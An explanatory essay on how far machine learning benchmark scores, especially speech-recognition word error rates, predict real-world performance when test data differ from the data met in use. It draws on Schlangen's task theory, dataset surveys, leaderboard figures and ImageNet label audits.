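# Benchmarks as proxies for real-world use when their test data are unrepresentative

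## Tasks, datasets and scores: the terms of the question

A machine learning benchmark is a shared test for computer systems that learn from examples. It has a fixed set of inputs with known correct answers, a rule for scoring a system's answers, and usually a public table of results. Researchers use benchmarks to compare methods, companies quote the scores when they release products, and customers look them up when choosing a product. But customers mostly want to know how a system will do on their own recordings or documents, and the benchmark's examples may come from other places, speakers or years.

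Benchmarks of this kind grew out of the need of DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, to find out whether the researchers it funded were making any progress. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), DARPA had paid for work on translation and object recognition that never came close to its promises. In the late 1980s it began to set concrete problems, hand out data for building solutions, and score the results on data the builders had not seen. Speech recognition was an early case. A prototype of TIMIT, a collection of recorded American English, came out on CD-ROM in December 1988, already split into one part for building systems and another for testing them. According to the textbook *fairness and machine learning* (2021), researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

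Thirty years later the practice had become routine. The linguist David Schlangen searched the 2018 proceedings of two leading conferences on natural language processing, the field that builds systems for handling human language, and got 94 hits for "introduce new dataset" and 101 for "introduce new task" (*Language Tasks and Language Games*, 2019). His *Targeting the Benchmark* (2021) describes the pattern behind those numbers. One group introduces a task along with a dataset, argues that it is hard enough to serve as a benchmark, and supplies a baseline, a first system whose score others can try to beat. Other groups beat that score, and research moves on to the next new task. Schlangen accepted that scores were rising and that many datasets had improved, but he objected that authors rarely explained why a higher score counted as progress, "and progress towards what".

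### The parts of a benchmark

Freiesleben and Zezulka divide a benchmark into a learning problem, a dataset, an evaluation metric and a leaderboard. The learning problem is the task of producing a certain output from a given input. In MNIST, a well-known early benchmark, the input is a small grey image of a handwritten digit and the output is the digit. The best methods now get about 99.87% of the test images right, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved.

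Speech transcription, also called automatic speech recognition (ASR), makes a better running example because people buy systems that do it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, runs a public comparison of these systems with several partners. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the comparison as of 27 March 2026, when it covered 86 systems and 12 datasets. It has eight test sets for short English recordings, including audiobooks, business meetings, companies' earnings calls, TED talks and speeches in the European Parliament.

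The metric is word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. Before counting errors, the leaderboard's software removes punctuation, capitalization and fillers such as "um" from both texts, and turns number words into digits. Choosing a metric therefore means deciding which errors matter, and a different user might decide otherwise. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, report on 300 workplace recordings full of file paths, phone numbers and similar items that are useless unless exact. Whisper large-v3 and Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had word error rates near 10% on these recordings, but Whisper got 87.31% of these items right and Parakeet 78.81%.

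The leaderboard then sorts the systems by their mean word error rate across the test sets.

### Training data and held-out data

A system that has already seen the test questions and their answers can score well by remembering them. Benchmark designers therefore split their data into training data and test data. The system learns from the training data, which developers may use however they like. The test data are held out, meaning that they are not used to build the system.

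When Schlangen wrote, a language benchmark normally supplied both training and test data. It measured how well a learning algorithm could learn a task from one dataset. He contrasted this with older computing benchmarks, which ran a standard workload on a finished machine built mainly for other purposes. Most current language systems have already been trained on other data. Cohere (2026), for example, trained its system Cohere Transcribe on half a million hours of audio and ran its own checks for overlap with test sets. Outsiders have to take such checks on trust, and Srivastav and colleagues concede that they cannot fully guarantee that no system has trained on the test data.

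Hume AI, a speech technology company, examined 11 widely used open-source speech recognition systems and found that several of the highest scorers reproduced the benchmark's transcript of a recording even when the audio contradicted it. The recordings came from LibriSpeech and VoxPopuli, both of which count towards the average score on the Open ASR Leaderboard. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes the private test sets since added to the leaderboard, but when they were introduced in May, the default average still came from the public data alone.

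### Two descriptions of one task

Schlangen defines a language task as a mapping from inputs to outputs, with language on at least one side, that must conform to a task description. In his 2019 paper, he writes the mapping as a function $\mathcal{L}: S \to A$, which assigns the right output in the set of possible outputs $A$ to each input in the set of possible inputs $S$. For transcription, $S$ contains every recording of speech anyone might make, and $A$ contains every text. Nobody can write that function out in full, so people specify it in two other ways.

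One is to state in words what the output should be: "transcribe this speech". Schlangen calls this the intensional description. The other is to provide examples, a dataset

$$\mathcal{X} = \{(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_m, y_m)\},$$

in which each $x$ is a recording and each $y$ its transcript, on the assumption that $y = \mathcal{L}(x)$ for every pair. This is the extensional description. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of how machine learning researchers make and use datasets, adopt the same distinction, extend it beyond language, and also illustrate it with speech recognition. In both works the dataset "exemplifies" the task.

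The two descriptions can differ even when the transcripts contain no mistakes. "Transcribe this speech" doesn't specify whether to include an "um", so each team has to decide that in its instructions to transcribers. The transcripts of the AMI corpus of meetings keep hesitations and repetitions, while those of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, leave them out.

Coverage causes more trouble, because even if every transcript in LibriSpeech were perfect, its pairs of recordings and transcripts would fit several task descriptions equally well, including "transcribe this speech", "transcribe this audiobook" and "transcribe a fluent reader who has the text in front of them". Checking the pairs one by one, which Schlangen calls verification, cannot show that the collection as a whole represents the wider task. That requires a separate argument, which he calls validation.

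### What an average error estimates

The score itself is an average. Take a system $f$ and a test set of $n$ pairs. For each pair a function $\ell$ measures how far the system's output $f(x_i)$ lies from the reference answer $y_i$. The error on the test set is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a system that misclassifies 60 of 1,000 images has an error of 6%, or an accuracy of 94%. Speech benchmarks usually pool errors over all the words in a test set, so long recordings count for more than short ones, but the reasoning below still applies.

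As a fact about those 1,000 images, the 94% needs no further assumption. People nearly always want it to hold for images outside the test set, and for that they need the expected error,

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big],$$

the average error the system would show on an unlimited supply of new pairs from a source $P$. Freiesleben and Zezulka give conditions that are together sufficient for treating $\hat{R}(f)$ as an estimate of $R_P(f)$. The test data must be independent of the system, which is the reason for holding them out. There must be enough of them. And they must be independent draws from $P$ itself, the same source as the new data. Weaker versions of these conditions will sometimes do. The same-source assumption, however, is not something a researcher can test directly, and it limits the population for which the estimate is valid.

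Having enough test data is a separate requirement from having the right test data. With 1,000 test images, an accuracy of 94% has a margin of sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points either way; with 100,000, the margin shrinks to about 0.15. The added precision applies only to the estimate of error on $P$, the source of the test data. If $P$ is audiobooks, a test set a hundred times larger gives a much better estimate of the error on audiobooks but no better an estimate of the error on meetings. An application's inputs come from some source $Q$, and its owner cares about $R_Q(f)$, the expected error on those inputs. Nothing in the formula for the test average connects it to $R_Q(f)$.

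In *New Report* (February 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes a related distinction for tests of language models. Benchmark accuracy is a model's accuracy on the fixed set of test questions, while generalized accuracy is its expected accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark.

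Cohere's published results show how much word error rates can depend on the source. The figures are percentages for three of the eight short-form English test sets, with the mean over all eight.

| System | Clean audiobooks | Meetings | Earnings calls | Mean of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 1.25 | 8.15 | 10.84 | 5.42 |
| Zoom Scribe v1 | 1.63 | 10.03 | 9.53 | 5.47 |
| IBM Granite 4.0 1B Speech | 1.42 | 8.44 | 8.48 | 5.52 |
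| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 1.54 | 11.86 | 9.43 | 5.83 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 2.01 | 15.95 | 11.29 | 7.44 |

Cohere Transcribe makes nearly nine times as many errors per word on earnings calls as on clean audiobooks. Some of that difference may come from the reference transcripts, which follow different conventions, but the audiobook error rate of 1.25% would still be a very poor forecast for a firm that transcribes earnings calls. The mean error rate of 5.42% gives each test set equal weight, though few customers will have equal amounts of each kind of recording. Five hours of parliamentary speeches count as much as a hundred hours of financial meetings.

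### Absolute scores and rankings

The table gives an absolute score for each system, such as 8.15%, and a ranking of the systems by those scores. Someone who can tolerate at most one wrong word in twenty needs the absolute scores, but someone who has already decided to buy a transcription system and only has to choose which one can manage with the ranking.

A ranking requires less of the data. System $f$ stays ahead of system $g$ when the source changes from $P$ to $Q$ as long as $R_Q(f) - R_Q(g)$ has the same sign as $R_P(f) - R_P(g)$, even if both error rates double. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe what happened when researchers used the original procedure to rebuild the test set of ImageNet, the benchmark that dominated image recognition research in the 2010s. Systems did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their order stayed the same. *The emerging science of machine learning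 benchmarks*, an essay on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls rankings, rather than measurements of individual models, the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

Rankings are less stable in speech recognition. Cohere Transcribe has the lowest mean error in Cohere's comparison of nine systems, and the lowest error on meetings, but it comes sixth on earnings calls, where IBM's system leads. The order also differs between short and long recordings. Srivastav and colleagues rank ElevenLabs Scribe v2 seventh on English clips of up to 30 seconds and first on longer ones, though the leaderboard uses a partly different set of sources for the longer recordings. On the short clips, only a tenth of a percentage point separates first place from third, so a small change in the data could reorder the top three.

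### The question and its origin

When a benchmark's data differ from the inputs a system will receive in some application, what can we infer from the system's score about its performance there? If systems' absolute scores would differ in that application, would they still rank in the same order?

Developers already act as though it is uncertain whether benchmark scores predict real-world performance. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gives error rates on LibriSpeech and other public test sets, then results on separate "real-world industry evaluation sets" with specialist vocabulary and long recordings. Cohere uses a second study, in which trained annotators compared transcripts of real-world audio, to support its claim that its gains extend to practical transcription.

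The question in its present form comes from two papers by Schlangen and the survey that adopted their terms. His 2019 paper introduced the definitions and asked how well a dataset exemplifies its task. The shorter version circulated as a preprint, *Targeting the Benchmark* (2020), and was published in 2021. Schlangen concentrated on tasks that researchers choose because success seems to require some general capability with language, and noted only in passing that some tasks, such as translation, have direct value to consumers.

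Paullada and colleagues, who first released their survey in 2020 and published the journal version in November 2021, cite that preprint and add a condition for practical tasks that it lacked. They write that a task that corresponds directly to a use is suitable as a benchmark if it fits that use closely and its examples are "sufficiently representative" of what systems will encounter in production. They do not specify how representative is sufficient. They also define a benchmark as a means "for comparing competing systems to each other", that is, for ranking them. The ImageNet result suggests that a ranking can sometimes hold even when the data give a badly misleading absolute score. Their condition may therefore be stricter than necessary for choosing between systems.

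## Deciding what the benchmark is meant to exemplify

Whether a benchmark has the right data depends on why its task matters. Paullada and colleagues ask for representative data only when a task matters because of its use. Researchers also set computers tasks that nobody would pay for, such as word-guessing games, because they think success requires an ability worth having. The inputs of a word game look nothing like the data in any application, but that need not make the game a worse test.

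### Three kinds of task

*Targeting the Benchmark* sorts tasks by where their value comes from. A product task has direct value to consumers. Schlangen's examples are translation and search, and speech transcription is another. An annotation task produces an object that linguistic theory defines. Dependency parsing, for instance, marks which word in a sentence depends grammatically on which other. A benchmark task is valuable only as a test, based on how well it tests one particular ability "and nothing else" and how well it separates learners with more of that ability from those with less.

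The last label is narrower than ordinary usage. The Open ASR Leaderboard would ordinarily be called a benchmark, but in this scheme transcription is a product task. Some tasks, such as question answering, fit under two headings, because companies want machines to answer their customers' questions and researchers have long used the task to test reading.

Schlangen wrote in 2019 that motivating a product task is "easy" because someone can measure its value to the consumer. If the consumer is another computer system that processes the output, evaluation shifts to the larger system. Many annotation tasks would fall under this rule, since few people want a parsed sentence for its own sake.

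Paullada and colleagues reduce the scheme to two reasons for caring about a task. The task may map directly to a use, or it may illustrate a cognitive capability, typical of humans, that people are trying to build into machines. They add that both reasons can apply at once. The slides for *Targeting the Benchmark* show the same two reasons in a diagram, where a task can be justified by an application or a capability.

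### Tasks that matter for their use

Paullada and colleagues require such a task to fit the use closely and to have sufficiently representative data. That is their wording, and Schlangen demands something different, that a dataset exemplify its task description. For example, a hospital might want software to transcribe doctors' dictated notes. A dataset with a fair share of every kind of recorded speech would exemplify "transcribe this speech" very well but would be a poor sample of doctors dictating. A dataset of only dictated notes would suit the hospital but exemplify the general task badly.

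Either condition can fail without the other. If the hospital needs a list of drugs and doses, transcription is the wrong task, even if the recordings are typical. If it does need transcripts but the recordings are of actors reading scripts, the data are wrong even though the task is right.

Benchmarks for computer buyers are older than machine learning benchmarks. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, trace them to a series of reports from 1962 that compared computers on specific prototype tasks, so buyers no longer had to weigh up different vendors' features one by one. By 1976 the US government was using standard libraries of mock programs when it bought computers.

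Developers of coding agents, which are language models that write and change software over many steps, now face the same problem. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) describes a way to make a benchmark resemble what a product's users ask for. The benchmark builder first measures the mix of requests in real use, including the types of task and the length of sessions, then classifies the benchmark's own prompts by the same method and compares the two mixes component by component. Any type of task that is common in use but rare in the benchmark needs new test items whose results can still be verified. The mix drifts as products and models change, so the builder should record when the target mix was measured.

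This lets a builder calculate whether a benchmark is "sufficiently representative", at least for the features the builder thought to measure. The procedure changes the requests but keeps the original benchmark's code repositories, so a benchmark could match its users' requests closely and still contain much tidier code than those users work on.

Another approach is to let users supply the inputs. On LM Arena, people enter their own requests, receive answers from different models and pick the one they prefer. Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025), in *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation*, credit this method with higher ecological validity, meaning closeness to real use, than tests with fixed questions and reference answers. However, it gives evaluators less control over what the test covers. The users are also often self-selected, so a law firm, for example, has no reason to think that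 their requests resemble its own.

Most language model benchmarks do not try to reproduce a real-world use in full. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 41% relied at least partly on constructed tasks, such as reading invented conversations and saying what each participant believes. Benchmarks built on constructed tasks need a justification other than their resemblance to real-world use.

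### Tasks that stand for a capability

Schlangen thought that authors usually left this justification implicit, so he reconstructed it:

1. To be good at a task $T$, an agent must possess a set of capabilities $C_T$.
2. Competent language users possess a set of capabilities $C_L$ and draw on them when they use language. The capabilities that the task needs are among them: $C_T \subseteq C_L$.
3. A system that models the task therefore models $C_T$.
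4. The ultimate goal is to model competent language use, so modelling $C_T$ is progress towards it.

On this argument, any task with an interesting set $C_T$ is a good task. One of his examples is natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. "All three nurses speak Polish" implies "At least two nurses speak Polish", and recognizing this seems to require understanding words like "all" and "at least". He quotes a 2018 paper that proposed inference as a benchmark on such grounds, saying that a model "must handle" quantification, tense, belief, ambiguity and several other phenomena.

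The weak point is the word "must" in the first step. People may need a capability for a task only because they cannot pick up the statistical patterns in a dataset that a machine can exploit. A program may therefore not need that capability, as *Targeting the Benchmark* acknowledges in a footnote. If a program succeeds without information that using the capability should require, the claimed link between task and capability is in doubt, although the result is first of all evidence against the dataset, not the task.

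Assuming the link holds, Schlangen ranks arguments of this kind by how much they claim, beginning with precision. "Task $T$ involves the capability to do task $T$" is always true and therefore uninformative. "Task $T$ involves the capability to compute the syntactic structure of a sentence" could turn out to be false, and Schlangen, following the philosopher Karl Popper, values it more for that reason. Such a statement needs terms from a theory of language rather than from the task itself. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78.2% of the articles at least defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested.

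Separability concerns how independent the capability $C_T$ is of the remaining capabilities, $C_L \setminus C_T$. In the strongest form that Schlangen describes, they are fully separate, so researchers could perfect a solution for $C_T$ without making the rest harder to handle. If the capabilities are entangled, researchers might have to discard a method that handles "all" and "some" well in pairs of written sentences when they want to build a system that can hold a conversation.

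Exhaustivity is how much of a capability $c$ a task $T$ brings out. At best, $T$ brings out all of $c$, and a model of $c$ built only for $T$ would also work for any other task that needs $c$. At worst, researchers have modelled only "$c$ as required by $T$". For example, an inference dataset that never uses "most" or "few" doesn't test much of quantification.

The last demand is transferability, which means that what a model has learned about $c$ by modelling $T$ has to be usable in other tasks that involve $c$. *Targeting the Benchmark* notes that this is strictly a property of models, not of tasks. It is also the easiest of these demands to test, because anyone can try the model on another task. Schlangen found in 2021 that few researchers were systematically studying what success at one task implied for others.

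There is more evidence now, though most of it is indirect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, estimated a few underlying capabilities from many test scores on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public comparison of language models, and used the estimates to predict scores on tests left out of the calculation. A new statistical model that separates size from capability predicted those scores better than an existing method did. The separation matters because language models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, tend to do better on most tests. In the usual factor analysis, which looks for common causes behind correlated scores, the dominant "capability" appeared to be a stand-in for size. Scores on two tests can therefore rise and fall together across models even if the tests have no specific ability in common.

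That is a reason for caution about a study that Schlangen co-wrote. In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) gave eight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters two large question-answering benchmarks, a set of dialogue games, and separate tests of individual cognitive abilities. Scores on causal and logical reasoning correlated with success on both the benchmarks and the games, while working memory and emotional intelligence correlated significantly only with the games. The first step of the argument needs this kind of evidence, which comes from testing which abilities correlate with success instead of assuming them. But eight models are very few, their sizes differ by a factor of ten, and the researchers call the analysis speculative.

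### When unrepresentative data do no harm

The two reasons for caring about a task lead to different demands on the data. For an application, the mix of inputs directly affects the result. Suppose a system makes errors at a rate $r_k$ on inputs of kind $k$, which make up a share $p_k$ of the benchmark and $q_k$ of the data met in use. The benchmark then gives an error of $\sum_k p_k r_k$, while the user gets $\sum_k q_k r_k$. Cohere Transcribe has error rates of 1.25% on clean audiobooks and 8.15% on meetings, so a benchmark with 90% of its words from audiobooks and 10% from meetings would give an error of 1.94%. A customer with the opposite mix would see 7.46%. Even if all its reference transcripts were perfect, the benchmark would understate that customer's error rate by a factor of nearly four.

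A claim about a capability has another form. It holds that a system without capability $c$ would probably have failed the test. The strength of the evidence from a pass is the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid c)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } c)},$$

and nothing in it refers to how often such inputs turn up in anybody's work. A very odd dataset can have a high ratio. *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse and visualize scientific data, adopts a stricter requirement called task validity: an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the intended capability. "Only if" keeps the bottom of the fraction small, so that a pass means something. "If" keeps the top large, so that a failure does too. Its developers support the claim by labelling every test case with the capability it should require. Labels make the claim explicit, but they cannot rule out that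 an agent solves the case in some other way.

Research on visual question answering, where a system answers questions about an image, shows why someone might choose unrepresentative data on purpose. As Schlangen recounts, Jacob Andreas and colleagues observed in 2016 that most questions in existing photograph datasets needed only one or two pieces of information from the picture. They were interested in compositionality, the ability to handle questions of arbitrarily complex structure, so they built SHAPES, a dataset of synthetic images and computer-generated sentences about how the objects in them were arranged. There is no practical need for a product that answers questions about artificial shapes, but this hardly matters for testing compositionality. A company whose app describes photographs to blind users, however, would learn almost nothing useful from the app's error rate on SHAPES.

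Artificial data can still harm a capability test if they remove what makes the capability hard. SHRDLU, a program from the early 1970s, conversed fluently about a small world of toy blocks. The philosopher John Haugeland objected that the blocks world approximates a playroom "more as a paper plane approximates a duck". Schlangen quotes this in *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding* (2023) as a warning about his own research programme. In visual question answering, researchers later returned to photographs, in effect claiming that natural images exemplified the task better.

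Bean and colleagues give the less dramatic example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, in which the examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's results on such questions would not predict how it copes with larger numbers. This matters even if no customer has large numbers to add, because the claim under test is about "mathematical reasoning" and the questions are a poor sample of what that covers. A capability benchmark therefore needs data that represent the full range of the capability its authors name.

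The most serious mistake is to justify a benchmark as a test of a capability and then use its score to predict performance in an application. An application needs its own set of capabilities, $C_A$, and success on $T$ is evidence only for $C_T$. Even if $C_T$ includes all of $C_A$, a system can have every necessary capability and still make far more errors on blurred photographs than on sharp ones.

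### From training material to finished models

In 2021, training systems on the benchmark's own data still limited what a score could show. One could no longer ask how far a system possesses capability $c$, only "to what extent can algorithm $A$ learn $c$ from dataset $D$". *Targeting the Benchmark* compares this to a school that prepares its students specifically for the tests, which most people would say undermines the tests. Someone who takes a language exam has learned the language elsewhere, whereas the systems of that time had often learned much of what they could do from another part of the same benchmark.

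When the training and test data both come from a dataset $D$, a high score shows that $D$ contains the information needed for the task as $D$ exemplifies it, and that this type of algorithm can extract that information. To conclude that the system has modelled the task and not just the dataset, Schlangen wants the model trained on $D$ to also do well on a second dataset $D'$, collected in another way for the same task. Shared training and test data also make a mismatch with an intended application harder to notice. A system can learn the peculiarities of one source and score higher on the test because of them, but it loses that advantage when its inputs come from elsewhere.

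Large language models changed the arrangement, because a user can put a task to them in words without training them on it. Schlangen (2024), in *LLMs as Function Approximators*, fits them into his earlier terms. A prompt contains a task description and usually a target input $x$. The description can be intensional ("translate English to French"), extensional (a few pairs of inputs and outputs), or both. Keep the description $d$ fixed and vary the input, and a model $M$ behaves as a function

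$$\hat{f}(x) = \mathrm{sample}(M, d, x),$$

where "sample" means drawing a response from the model. The author of the prompt had some function $f^*$ in mind. The basic question for an evaluation is how closely $\hat{f}$ approximates $f^*$, and researchers can still answer it with a test set of inputs and reference outputs.

Once a benchmark drops its training data, its score describes a finished system that a customer could use, much as scores on older computing benchmarks did. The score also applies to a particular prompt, so a company that writes its own instructions gets a different function from the one in the benchmark. In 2024 Schlangen judged that models did not cope particularly well with insignificant changes of wording. He also asked whether similar descriptions work equally well, for instance "summarize this news article" for sports and for entertainment. Benchmark designers still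 need to choose the right test inputs, because a set of audiobooks doesn't resemble meetings, with or without training data.

A general model may also have had earlier exposure to the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that base models, which have had only the first and largest stage of training, reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input. A model may also have practised the type of task without having seen the test items. According to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), this can make rankings misleading, since one model may outrank another only because it has had more exposure to the task.

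One remedy, called train-before-test, trains every model on the task before comparing them. This deliberately brings back the preparation that Schlangen had compared to coaching students for an exam. It also makes the results depend on a training set again. For reasoning tasks, different training sets can leave the same base model with substantially different scores, and the training data supplied with a benchmark may not match its test. MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, tests general knowledge, but its training data focus on reading comprehension. The 2026 paper therefore proposes a version that needs no separate training set.

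### Can any dataset exemplify a general ability?

Raji and colleagues reject part of the capability argument outright. They hold that no dataset can adequately embody an aim such as general language understanding or general object recognition. Their title refers to a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, and finds an odd assortment of rooms and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. The same five researchers wrote the survey that gives two reasons for caring about a task. In the survey, they accept that a capability can justify a benchmark if researchers can define the capability outside the task and show that it transfers. In the Grover paper, they deny that the famous "general" benchmarks meet any such condition.

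Part of their evidence is how the tasks were chosen. The creators of GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a collection of English tests, gathered about 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues. They narrowed these down largely on practical grounds, such as licensing, awkward formats and whether existing systems still had room to improve. The resulting collection doesn't map out the skills that understanding requires or cover the varied ways people use language.

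Another complaint is that such tests mix knowledge of a language with knowledge of the world. In one item that Schlangen reproduces, the reader must use a short passage about Barq's root beer to answer whether it is a Pepsi product. According to the passage, the Coca-Cola Company bottles the drink, but Pepsi is never mentioned, so the reader has to know that the two companies are rivals. Knowledge of English is fairly self-contained and carries over from text to text, but knowledge of the world is endless, so no dataset can sample it fairly.

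The finiteness of datasets is not a strong argument by itself, because a finite sample can support conclusions about a definite population. Pollsters, for example, draw conclusions about millions of people from a thousand of them. A benchmark can sample earnings calls in the same way, but it can't sample "language understanding", at least until someone says what belongs to it and in what proportions. The objection is therefore strongest as a complaint about missing definitions. Schlangen, who agrees with that complaint, wrote in 2021 that there was no theory of how, or whether, language competence breaks down into capabilities that a system could learn separately.

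Schlangen's direct reply is to name the capabilities first and then design tests in which world knowledge plays a controlled part. He proposes dialogue games such as Taboo, in which one player describes a word without using it or certain related words, and the other has to guess it. By picking the words, the designer determines what knowledge the players need. He links each type of game to a model of what understanding involves, such as keeping track of what the players have said and what the other player believes. This approach deals with the mixing of the two kinds of knowledge, but it does not provide a general measure. *On General Language Understanding* (2023), another of his papers from the same year, treats understanding as a multifaceted phenomenon whose characteristics differ between types of situation. Even so, clembench, the collection of games that Schlangen and colleagues maintain,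 combines all its results into one score between 0 and 100.

Kearns replies with a statistical argument that although individual benchmarks have flaws, many together should give a better estimate of the ability they are all meant to measure. Combining benchmarks works when their flaws differ, but it would not help with a flaw they share, for example if all of them consisted of English text.

The objection therefore succeeds against claims of "general" ability, but not against narrower ones. For example, a well-made dataset can support the claim that a system handles quantifiers in written English sentences. Raji and colleagues themselves recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks, and systematic test suites for probing broader behaviour.

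### Do people agree on what the task is?

Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues (2023) say in *It Takes Two to Tango* that Schlangen, among others, assumes people generally understand a task in the same clear way. If they don't, which can happen with practical tasks too, two experts can disagree about a benchmark without either having made a mistake, because each compares the data with a different idea of the task.

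The researchers asked 46 practitioners to rate, from 1 to 6, how clearly and consistently the field defines eight language tasks. No task got a 6 from everyone. Translation and coreference resolution (working out which expressions refer to the same thing) did comparatively well. Natural language inference and sentiment analysis did worse, with ratings from 2 to 6. They also read the papers behind the benchmarks that respondents mentioned most often. Two datasets had creators who called the task summarization, but one was meant to test whether models could produce novel wording and handle various domains, and the other to test for knowledge from outside the benchmark.

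The survey is weaker evidence than the reading of the papers. Of the 46 respondents, 32 were academic researchers and only six worked on deployed systems. Few ratings fell below 4. Respondents also rated how clear the definitions were without giving their own, because collecting and comparing those was not feasible. The survey therefore shows that people perceive some vagueness, but not that they mean different things.

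It is also a little unfair to Schlangen. He points out that task descriptions are usually informal, and he asks dataset builders to make sure that a task poses an unambiguous challenge to capable language users. He also cites a study in which annotators disagreed about inference without anyone being at fault. His formal definition is more vulnerable, because it makes a task a function with one right output for each input, and a news article has many good summaries. In his 2024 paper, Schlangen grants that summarization is better modelled as a mapping from a text to a set of summaries, possibly with some better than others. That change allows for several correct answers to one input, but the account still cannot settle which of two task descriptions people should adopt.

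A hospital buying transcription software can decide what a benchmark should exemplify for its own purposes, for instance that "um" should be left out and drug names must be exact. Nobody has the same authority over "inference" or "sentiment". For such tasks, Subramonian and colleagues suggest that benchmark creators write down which capabilities they believe the task involves, how others might contest the correct outputs, and what the field could conclude if a model did exceptionally well. Outsiders can then compare the data with that statement. A popular dataset can still change what the task means. Subramonian and colleagues say that SQuAD, a dataset of questions about given passages, arguably shifted what practitioners meant by question answering from searching for information to reading comprehension.

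## Checking the dataset against the task description

Once a benchmark's builders have said which task their dataset should represent, anyone can check whether it does. The natural first step is to verify the reference answers, because every later check relies on them being right.

### Are the answers correct?

Verifying a dataset means comparing each answer with the task description, but in practice the annotators who supply or confirm the answers work from a simpler instruction. *Targeting the Benchmark* gives the example of a task described as classifying entailment relations between sentences. The instruction might ask annotators whether sentence B could normally also describe a situation that sentence A describes well. If the instruction and the description differ, annotators can follow the instruction perfectly and still produce wrong answers for the task.

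ImageNet's creators chose 1,000 classes from WordNet, a database of English words, and typed the class names into search engines. They labeled each image with the class name they had searched for. Paid online workers then looked at a grid of images for one class and selected every image that contained such an object, regardless of what else was in it. The workers never chose between labels and did not know what the other classes were. Since ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, they could easily accept a picture of one breed under the name of another.

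In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) checked the official labels of 10,000 ImageNet images, ten from each class. They gathered plausible labels for each image from the predictions of ten models and asked workers to confirm or reject each label separately. Other workers then chose one label for every distinct object and identified the main object. Of the 10,000 images, 2,156 contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes. In 650 of these, most annotators thought the main object was not the one the official label named. For nearly 40% of all the images, workers had confirmed another label at least as often as the official one.

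These labels can make a score too low when an image contains several objects. Image recognition systems were over 10% less accurate on such images, but the difference almost vanished when the researchers accepted the name of any object in the picture. The labels can also make a score too high. ImageNet has a class for the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet, but people consider the military uniform to be the main object in many of that class's pictures. Systems still answer "pickelhaube", probably because they have learned which label ImageNet gives to such scenes. ImageNet counts this answer as correct, even though it is wrong if the task is to name the main object. The new annotations may also contain errors, because the workers weren't experts and may have labeled terriers less accurately than the original search results.

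Dataset builders often give the same items to several annotators and measure how far they agree. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) distinguish disagreement caused by careless mistakes or unclear guidelines from legitimate differences of interpretation. Their example of a legitimate difference is whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most speakers of American English would say no, but some regulators have argued that it does. Adding annotators can correct for careless mistakes, and better guidelines can clarify the task, but neither removes the ambiguity in the burrito example. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that 20% of the examples across several entailment datasets are significantly ambiguous.

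When annotators disagree about an example and the reference answer is whatever most of them said, the best strategy is to predict the majority answer. A system can learn from the training data what annotators usually say, and may then outscore every individual human, because the humans are only reporting their own judgement. This may explain some reports of "superhuman" language understanding.

Checking every answer by hand takes a lot of work, so auditors often start with the items that systems get wrong. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran 12 vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, on 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks. All 12 models failed on 695 items, and manual checks found that 27.8% of those were defective. This method finds errors efficiently, but it misses wrong labels that systems have learned to reproduce, as with the pickelhaube, because those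 answers are marked correct.

### The giraffe problem

Schlangen describes a hypothetical image description dataset in which every sentence is accurate but every picture shows a giraffe. The dataset would pass verification and may exemplify the task "describe this picture of a giraffe" quite well, but it is a poor example of "describe this image".

Validation is meant to find such problems, but Schlangen calls it "a less formalised process" than verification. Bowman and Dahl write that there is no general way to prove that a benchmark measures its task, but they set minimum requirements for language benchmarks. The data should reflect the full range of language in the chosen domain and plausibly test everything the task involves. A system should also be unable to get near human performance without doing what the task involves.

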